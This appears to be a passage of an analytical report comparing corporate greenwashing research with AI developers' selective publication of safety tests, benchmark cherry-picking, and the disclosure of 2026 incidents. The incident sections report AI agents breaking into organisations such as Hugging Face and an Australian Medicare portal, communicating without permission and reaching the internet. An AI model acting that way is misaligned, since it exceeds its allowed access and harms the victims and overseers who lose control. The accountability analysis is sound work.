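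Scrutiny also reduced understatement, though the evidence is weaker. In a deregulated state with no Sierra Club members, a $1 billion fall in profits was associated with 188 percent more understatement, compared with 133 percent in one with average membership. This increase was less than a third smaller, while exaggeration fell by almost two thirds.

These results support Lyon and Maxwell's central prediction that scrutiny reduces greenwash. They also suggest that the source of the pressure matters, since pressure from investors made utilities hide their achievements, while pressure from environmental groups and regulators brought their reports closer to the truth. However, the utilities had all chosen to join the registry, so the study could not include any that responded to scrutiny by staying out.

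Lyon and Maxwell's most distinctive prediction, that cleaner firms go quiet under pressure, has less support. The closest evidence is a 2018 study by Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis, which, as Kim and Cheng describe it, found that some companies hide environmental achievements to avoid accusations of greenwashing. But in Lyon and Maxwell's model, a good firm goes quiet only when it knows of a failure, and these companies may have feared an unfair accusation. None of the studies here measured what managers knew, which researchers would need to distinguish the two explanations.

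Companies also stop reporting on their climate targets, often under little outside pressure. In 2025, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu published a study of about 1,000 companies that had set emission targets for 2020. They found that 9 percent missed their targets and another 31 percent stopped reporting on them, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met them. Investors and the press barely reacted to the missed targets. The companies that stopped reporting therefore had little reason to fear exposure, and they probably stopped because nobody was asking about the targets.

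Even when a company meets a climate target, its promise may not have caused the emissions cuts. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), who built a database of climate targets at companies in the Russell 3000 index from 2000 to 2024, note that it is difficult to separate voluntary cuts from those that carbon prices, subsidies or regulations would have caused anyway.

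## Which safety test results AI developers publish

Marquis and Toffel could use Trucost's estimates to judge what companies had left out of their reports. Nobody produces similar estimates for AI safety, so researchers can count the gaps in what developers publish but usually can't tell what the missing results would show.

### How much is missing

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as booking travel online or editing files, with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use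 had system cards of their own.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says developers are much more open about what their agents can do than about safety, and calls this "a weaker form of safety washing". The difference is smaller than that suggests. Developers published capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skill, for only nine of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for at most five. They published neither for most of the agents, which is closer to general silence than to selective disclosure.

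Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself. Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, but a system card for that model did not count as information about the agent. This rule is reasonable because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and the limits on what it may do. But it means that the 25 agents without published results may still have been tested in some form, such as through tests of the underlying model.

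Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checks which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It looks at nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, which cover areas such as resistance to misuse, bias and factual accuracy. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible safety results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

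This gap partly reflects the report's choice of benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that the leading developers test for safety internally but rarely report results on a common set of benchmarks. A developer could therefore publish dozens of pages on its own safety tests and still leave most of the table blank, and outsiders could not easily compare its results with a rival's.

Results can also be hard to compare when a developer uses a familiar measure. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's score on the capabilities index created by the research group Epoch AI. But Anthropic used a different selection of benchmarks and warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to the public ones.

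Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Such differences do not necessarily reflect dishonesty, because prompting a model differently can change its score. But 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings, and the outsiders gave about 17 percent of them.

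The developer was the only source for 0.8 percent of safety results, compared with 15.1 percent of results on agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step tasks. However, the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and contains only published results, so it can show that outsiders run most of the public safety benchmarks but not how many tests developers ran privately and never reported.

Outsiders also can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them independent. Developers reported little about bias and environmental impact, and less over time. Independent researchers covered bias more rigorously, but only developers can say with authority where their training data came from, what a model cost, or how they treat the people who label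 data and moderate content.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and 376 had sections or fields on safety. More popular models did not have fuller documentation, and the developer's identity was a better predictor than popularity. This suggests that having many users does not create much pressure to disclose. But the researchers measured documentation by counting safety-related keywords, which has the same weakness as counting how much oil companies wrote about the environment after the Exxon Valdez spill. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content without describing any test of whether it did.

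### Publishing the best of many tests

A developer can also run the same test many times and publish only the best score. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested several private versions of a model at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

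This matters because every score is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what the site's margins of about 20 points imply. On average, a single copy would score its true value, but the best of two would score about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

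Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. With a standard error of 10, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points nearly a quarter of the time. But this does not remove the problem, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences.

Arena's better argument is that new users keep voting after a model's release, which reduces the effect of luck. A lucky lead of 20 points would fall to 10 once there were as many new votes as old ones, and to 5 once there were three times as many. Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as votes accumulate. It also objected to a simulation in the paper that suggested much larger gains, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated versions varied. The paper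 reports the simulation's results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

When the versions really differ, picking the highest scorer also tends to find a better model, which Arena considers a benefit of testing. The published score is then fairly informative if the developer releases the version that earned it, but Singh and colleagues say the site did not guarantee that developers would do so.

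Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to mark some scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, including those of private versions.

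The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer, so this episode is not evidence that developers choose their safety scores in the same way. If they did, the error could last longer, because new votes can correct a leaderboard score but the figure in a system card is usually fixed. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests. Its developer runs a 200-request test ten times, with new requests each time, and publishes the best run. On average, that run would show a refusal rate of about 93 percent, so the apparent failure rate would fall from 10 percent to about 7. A reader who knew about the ten runs could allow for this, much as the buyer in Milgrom's model allows for the facts that a salesman leaves out, but a reader who sees only the published figure cannot.

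### A selectivity score for a system card

Marquis and Toffel's selectivity score can also work for a system card if tests replace pollutants and the severity of the risk replaces the cost of the damage. The developer, tests and weights in the example below are invented.

The developer publishes results for seven of the ten safety tests relevant to the model. The table gives two sets of weights, each adding up to 100. One is for readers who care most about rare disasters, and the other is for those who care most about harms that already affect many users.

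| Safety test | Result published? | Weight, disasters first | Weight, everyday harms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No | 30 | 2 |
| Help with chemical weapons | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | No | 20 | 10 |
| Automating AI research | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Deception and sabotage | No | 15 | 5 |
| Resistance to users who try to bypass safeguards | Yes | 5 | 15 |
| Bias | Yes | 3 | 15 |
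| Abusive language | Yes | 2 | 15 |
| False statements | Yes | 3 | 20 |
| Leaks of personal data | Yes | 2 | 15 |

The developer has reported 70 percent of the tests. For the reader who worries about disasters, those tests carry 35 percent of the weight, so the score is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, slightly more selective than the 0.30 for Marquis and Toffel's railway company. For the reader who worries about everyday harms, they carry 83 percent of the weight, so the score is 0.70 − 0.83 = −0.13. If all ten tests counted equally, the score would be 0.

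The same card can therefore look like greenwashing or the opposite, depending on how the tests are weighted. If a developer publishes seven of ten tests, the score is positive, which suggests greenwashing, whenever the three missing tests carry more than 30 percent of the weight.

Environmental researchers have a partial answer to this problem. Trucost puts a price on each ton of a pollutant, and although people dispute those prices, they can see them. The weight on biological weapons depends on how likely a model is to contribute to an attack and how many people the attack would kill, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100. If the reader who puts everyday harms first raised that weight from 2 to 200, the score would go from −0.13 to 0.42.

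The score also depends on who decides which tests belong on the list. If the developer added ten trivial tests with no weight and published them all, it would have reported 17 tests out of 20. The disaster-minded reader's score would rise from 0.35 to 0.50, which is sensible because padding a card with minor tests makes it look fuller than it is. But a developer that chose its own list could leave out the three tests it did not publish and score 0, the same as a developer that published nothing.

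### Untested, withheld or published elsewhere

A test result may be missing from a system card because the developer never ran the test, ran it and withheld the result, or published the result elsewhere. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, treats "selective testing or disclosure practices" as a single issue. Lyon and Maxwell would count only withholding a known failure as greenwash, so it helps to distinguish selective testing from selective disclosure.

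Results published elsewhere are easiest to identify, because outsiders can search for them. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists several. Google's 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a separate 45-page paper on tests of whether its models could evade oversight. OpenAI kept a web page of updated safety results for nine models. In the hypothetical example, if the developer had published its cyberattack results in a separate paper, counting them would lower the disaster-minded reader's score from 0.35 to 0.25.

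Withholding is visible when a developer mentions a test but not its result. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's card for Llama 4 Maverick named tests of chemical, biological and cyber risks but gave no figures. Staufer and colleagues report that the software company HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but did not publish the method or results. Trucost would not count disclosures like these. In these cases, outsiders can be fairly sure that a result exists, but not that it is bad.

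If a developer says nothing about a test, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it ran the test. The Future of Life Institute found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety results in DeepSeek's 22-page report on its R1 model, but either company might have run tests privately. In their study of 30 AI agents, Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something did not exist. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but offered substantive comments on only four agents, so most of the gaps stayed ambiguous.

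As in Dye's model, a missing test result is more suspicious when outsiders think the developer probably ran the test. It is therefore much more suspicious if the developer has a safety framework that commits it to running the test before every release.

Promises about outside testing are too loose to have this effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's framework, under which outside parties test its models "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, under which they do so "when available and feasible". Either company could publish a system card without third-party results and still keep its promise, so readers can infer little when those results are missing.

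Someone with access to a developer's internal records could tell whether the developer never tested for a risk or tested for it and withheld the result. Charnock and colleagues argue for giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, including to staff and documents. They propose letting the developer remove sensitive details from the evaluators' report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would also say whether any removal affected their conclusions. Most outside evaluators have tested models from outside the company, so they could check a model's behaviour but not the developer's unpublished tests.

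### Developers' reasons

In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, some developers indicated that they gave reporting on social impacts low priority unless it helped sell the product or was needed to comply with rules. This is probably the most believable explanation for the gaps in what developers publish, since it does not flatter the people who gave it. It suggests that many gaps come from a lack of demand, just as companies stopped reporting on climate targets when nobody was asking about them.

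Google said it would publish a detailed technical report on Gemini 2.5 once the models were generally available, because it regarded the early release as a preview. Readers of the first model card could not tell whether the missing details would be reassuring. Delay can also help a developer avoid attention, but if it has promised to publish, outsiders can at least check whether it does.

Safety is sometimes a reason to withhold test details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and suggests that developers remove sensitive material not essential to the results. This risk justifies withholding a model's instructions for making a pathogen, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold whether the model could produce them. A developer that cites danger should therefore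 usually still be able to publish its overall conclusion.

### Unfavourable results

Developers do publish bad news about safety. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards because the model might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 122-page system card, which also covered a second model, reported more than ten tests of biological and chemical risks. It also included about 30 pages on problems such as deception, hidden goals and sabotage, and described testing by the outside group Apollo Research.

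A developer that wanted to publish only flattering facts would not have released all of this. But a dangerous capability is partly good news for an AI company, because a model that could help someone make weapons is probably also good at legitimate science. The admission may have impressed some customers and investors as much as it worried them. Evidence that a model deceives its users, or that its safeguards fail, has no such benefit, so publishing it is a better sign of candour.

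None of the studies that counted gaps recorded whether the published results were favourable. Staufer and colleagues, for example, noted whether an agent had internal safety results, not whether it passed the tests. These studies can show that developers publish little, but not that they selectively withhold unfavourable results. To test for that, researchers would need to know the unpublished results.

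## How AI incidents become public

A developer can usually keep the result of a safety test to itself, because nobody else saw the test. When an AI agent gets into another organisation's computers, it may leave traces there that could reveal the incident to outsiders without the developer's help. Such intrusions happened several times in 2026, mostly while developers were training or testing the agents.

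### Who told the public first

The first of these cases to become public was a break-in at Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of its infrastructure. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company did not yet know which model powered the agents. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report the same day.

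The table covers eight cases. Most of the dates come from an Associated Press chronology that Broadband Breakfast published as *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Where the date a developer knew is marked "by", the developer may have known much earlier.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
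| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Break-in at one company (Meta) | Before August | By 5 August | 5 August | Meta |
| Posts on a German software wiki (OpenAI) | Before September | By 5 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Break-ins at three companies (Google) | May | By 18 September | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked |
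| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Failed attempts on a Canadian government site (OpenAI suspected) | 28 May and 9 June | Link unconfirmed | 28 September | Transluce, a research lab |
| False tip on a Philadelphia police site (Anthropic) | 18 July | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

The developer was the first to make the incident public in four of the eight cases, though Google disclosed its break-ins only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. The organisation that the agents had entered was first in two cases, and outside researchers were first in the other two.

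Others were first to disclose each of OpenAI's cases in the table. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the German wiki episode public only after researchers published their report on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But Hugging Face had not publicly identified the culprit when OpenAI came forward in July, so OpenAI could perhaps have stayed silent.

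OpenAI has also volunteered cases that the table leaves out. On 25 September it reported that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways. In October it disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company took months to discover or disclose those two.

### Ninety-eight days in Australia

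The Medicare case has the best-documented timeline, because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order. The agent entered the portal, which holds statistics on health spending, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and testing runs. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

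OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI therefore had a better channel available, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

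The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 43 of the 98 days between the break-in and his announcement, and the government had the email for the last 14.

Government staff also had reasons to delay disclosure. They first rated the impact as low, and they worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". An organisation that agents have broken into is therefore not always a reliable check on the developer. Hugging Face published within a week, but Services Australia had not noticed the break-in and then wanted time before it became public.

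OpenAI had just promised to report such incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, the public would have heard about the Medicare breach by 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the deadlines do little to limit the time before that decision.

### When does a company know?

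Lyon and Maxwell's model has a single manager who either knows about a failure or does not. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is hard to fit into this model. In late May, a team inside the company noticed some agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. Someone who blamed the company for disclosing late could date its knowledge from May, while its executives could reasonably date it from July.

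Accounts also conflict over who alerted whom. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. California's attorney general says in a lawsuit filed in November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Martin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that Hugging Face told OpenAI "weeks later". If OpenAI's dates are correct, that cannot be right, because OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility eight days after the attack ended. The dispute matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because a company that relies on its victims to report incidents will miss any that the victims miss.

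Outsiders have found earlier signs too. According to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered the event. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought it went further than the report described, though they found no evidence of a breach. A table of dates cannot show this disagreement because it is about how much OpenAI disclosed.

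### Did one disclosure lead to others?

At least four of the eight cases had already happened when Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, but were not yet public. Anthropic came forward two weeks later and Meta within three weeks. This looks like how oil companies responded after the Exxon Valdez spill, except that the AI companies were reporting their own incidents.

Fear of exposure could explain it. Once a victim had described an attack by AI agents, other victims and journalists were more likely to look for similar attacks, so a developer that kept quiet had a higher chance of exposure, which Lyon and Maxwell call α.

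Developers may also have started looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review that probably grew out of the Hugging Face investigation. These reviews raised the companies' informedness, θ, so disclosures could have increased even if the companies feared exposure no more than before.

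The clearest link between two disclosures is a contractor, the security start-up Irregular, which ran the tests in which Meta's model broke into another company. Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta episode involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's announcement may have pushed Meta to publish, or Irregular may have told both companies about the problem at around the same time.

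Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's model broke into three companies. Google disclosed the break-ins 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, and only when a newspaper asked. If Google knew about the break-ins in early August, its rivals' openness was not enough to make it publish. If it learned about them in September, it may have responded quickly.

These cases are too few to show which explanation is right. The studies of shareholder proposals could compare companies that received a proposal with similar companies that did not. Here there is no comparison group, because every developer could read the Hugging Face notice on the same day. Only four developers appear in the table, and three of them used the same contractor. Agents were also becoming more capable during these months, so incidents and disclosures might both have increased even without an example to follow. The Associated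 Press chronology starts with Hugging Face, so it would omit an earlier disclosure that attracted little attention.

The Hugging Face notice still probably brought some cases to light sooner. The best evidence is the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had missed for weeks before it went back through its records. There is much less evidence that public pressure made any company publish an incident it already knew about and would otherwise have hidden.

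### The cases nobody can count

An incident can stay hidden because the developer never checks its logs or doesn't disclose what it finds in them. The target may not notice the intrusion, or may not know whose agent was responsible. Transluce, for example, could not confidently link the attempts on the Canadian site to OpenAI. A regulator may also know about an incident without telling the public. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when.

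Analysts could, in principle, estimate the total number of AI incidents with the method used by biologists who mark one catch of fish from a lake and count the marked fish in a second catch to estimate the lake's population. Suppose a developer lists 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five appear on both lists. Since the developer listed half of the incidents the researchers found, its list seems to cover half of all incidents, which implies a total of 40.

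This method works only if neither list influences the other. If the developer listed three of the five shared incidents because researchers had found them first, its independent list would have had 17 incidents, two of them shared, and the estimate would be 85 instead of 40. Incidents that leave no public trace are also less likely to appear on either list, and no calculation from the two lists can account for them.

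California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare, partial count of AI incidents. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of these public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that outside researchers had also found fewer than 80.

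If both figures are right, OpenAI published about a third of the incidents it knew about. This does not show that it hid the worst ones. On Marquis and Toffel's measure, OpenAI's score would be below zero if the published cases accounted for more than 34 percent of the total harm, and the Hugging Face attack alone might have done that. Many of the other cases could be minor, and some may never have affected an outside system. The state has complained that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the incidents were. The figure of 80 also includes only incidents OpenAI had found.

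OpenAI's rules for choosing what to publish make the public cases a poor guide to how often incidents happen. In September it said that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), it now prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible way to help other researchers, but it means that OpenAI might publish the first incident of some type and leave out the next 50.

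### What the official inquiries have added

Inquiries can force companies to hand over records, but so far they have produced more recommendations than findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that on 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach without releasing the review's findings. The detailed timeline became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. Australian police told a separate parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

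US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and chaired a hearing on 30 September. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

The California case has produced the most informative number, but it may also discourage openness, because the attorney general built the case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A company that publishes its incidents gives regulators evidence to use against it, while one that keeps them secret may escape attention, much as silent firms do in Lyon and Maxwell's model. No court has yet tested the state's claims, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

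Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a partial remedy proposed by an Australian parliamentary committee: regulators could not use the information in some compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. A company that has already been harmed by disclosing an incident would presumably want its rivals to have to disclose theirs.

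## Reporting standards that fix what must be disclosed

A reporting standard limits selective disclosure by specifying what every company must publish and how to measure it. American factories have had to report their toxic releases since the 1980s, and the first comparable rules for AI developers took effect in 2025.

The case for standards rests on four premises:

- A fixed list stops a company from swapping an embarrassing figure for a flattering one.
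- Common units let outsiders compare companies.
- Outsiders who know the list can see which entries are blank.
- A regulator can punish a company for a missing or false entry.

A compulsory list of disclosures also makes outsiders nearly certain that a firm has measured each item, so in Dye's model fewer firms could hide poor results, even without fines.

### Where companies keep a choice

The most widely used environmental standards come from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit that published its first guidelines in 2000. The standards set the units for each item, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for greenhouse gases. But each company reports on the topics it judges "material", meaning those that reflect its most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people. It must also publish an index that shows which required items it omits and gives a reason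 for each. Confidentiality is an accepted reason, and readers have to trust the company that it applies.

In 2013 Olivier Boiral compared 23 GRI reports by energy and mining companies with what the press and other outsiders had said about the same companies. The companies claimed GRI's top grade at the time, A or A+, for all 23 reports. That grade rewarded companies for covering many indicators, yet the reports left out 90 percent of the significant negative events that Boiral found. GRI's list already included major spills and environmental fines, so a longer list would not have helped. The companies faced no penalty for leaving these events out.

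CDP's questionnaire handles blanks better. It divides the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers into 15 categories, and the company must state whether each one is relevant and whether it has calculated a figure for it. Outsiders can therefore tell a company that has not measured something from one that considers it unimportant, although a company could still falsely claim not to have a figure. Answering is voluntary, and a company can ignore the questionnaire and receive an F, or answer privately so that the public sees nothing.

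The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued two standards in 2023 for governments to adopt. Under these standards, information is material if it could influence investors. If a mine leaked arsenic into a river in a country with weak courts, the leak would count as a significant impact under GRI's definition. But if the leak was unlikely to cost the company much, the company could leave it out of an ISSB report and still comply.

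Under the European Union's 2023 sustainability standards, a topic is material if it matters to investors or if the company's impact is large. The company decides which topics are material, and an auditor reviews its decision. The 2023 version requires a company to give a detailed explanation if it decides climate change is not material, but not if it decides the same about pollution or water.

The EU has since cut back these rules, which were meant to cover about 50,000 companies. A directive adopted in February 2026 limits them to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removes over 80 percent of the original group. In December 2025 EFRAG, which drafts the standards, proposed cutting the required data points by 61 percent, and the European Commission was due to adopt a shortened list during 2026. A shorter list need not make reports more selective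 if it keeps the most damaging pollutants. Reducing the number of companies probably matters more, because those no longer covered can go back to choosing what they publish.

A standard also leaves room for selective disclosure if companies can choose the unit they report on, as utilities did when they reported single projects to the voluntary American registry. Britain avoided this problem in 2013 by requiring listed companies to publish emissions for the whole company. But each company must also report its emissions relative to its size, and it chooses the measure of size. If emissions rise by 10 percent, physical output by 5 percent and revenue by 25 percent, then emissions per unit of output rise by about 5 percent, but emissions per pound of revenue fall by 12 percent. A reader who looks only at the ratio will draw a conclusion that depends on the company's choice, although the total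 is also published.

### What mandatory carbon reporting changed

Since 2010, American facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year have generally had to report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures. The rule leaves little to the company's judgement, and the fine for breaking it can exceed $100,000 a day. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end the requirement for most facilities.

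In 2021, Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang studied the reporting rule's effect on power plants. Regulators already had separate data on these plants' carbon dioxide, so the researchers could see what the plants emitted before the rule and did not have to rely on the new reports. Plants covered by the rule reduced their emission rates by 7 percent compared with plants that were not, close to the 7.9 percent fall that *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* found at industrial facilities. But they also found that companies with both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to the plants that did not have to report, so the fall overstates the benefit to the climate.

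Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) studied Britain's 2013 rule using verified data from the EU's emissions trading scheme, which companies had to supply whether or not they published anything in their annual reports. After the rule, British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to those of similar European companies, with no significant change in financial performance. Britain had begun taxing the carbon in power-station fuel six months before the rule, so the estimate is most reliable for companies outside the power industry.

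These studies are useful because they measured emissions separately from the required reports, and changes in the reports alone can mislead. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the toxic releases that American factories reported with readings from air monitors. The factories reported large reductions in lead and nitric acid that the monitors did not confirm. A mandatory figure can still be wrong if the company estimates it and nobody independently measures the emissions.

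Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim studied mandatory reporting in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa and found that the rules made reports longer and more common. They also found that companies became more likely to seek outside assurance and adopt reporting guidelines, although the rules did not require either.

The evidence that mandatory reporting reduces emissions comes from rules that specified which quantity to report and what method to use, and that required every covered company to report. There is much less evidence for standards that let companies decide what is material, and most of the AI rules are closer to those standards.

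### What the AI rules fix

The table compares the three American state laws with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety rules apply to the most advanced models.

| Rule | What it fixes | What the developer chooses | What is public | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Topics of the safety framework and contents of the release report | Tests, thresholds and level of detail | Framework and release report | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
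| EU code of practice | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Tests and acceptable level of risk | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Framework and release report | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly audit | Tests, thresholds and auditor | Framework, release report and redacted audit report | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |

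California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it standardises only basic facts that are unlikely to embarrass a developer. When a developer releases a model, it must publish its web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

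Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their own framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or a model evading control. In the invented system card from earlier, the tests closest to this definition cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and deception and sabotage. They carried 75 percent of the weight for the reader most worried about disasters and 19 percent for the reader most worried about everyday harms, so SB 53 requires very little disclosure of what matters to the second reader.

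The developer writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability, and the law does not specify which tests to run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer can comply by publishing the information in a system card.
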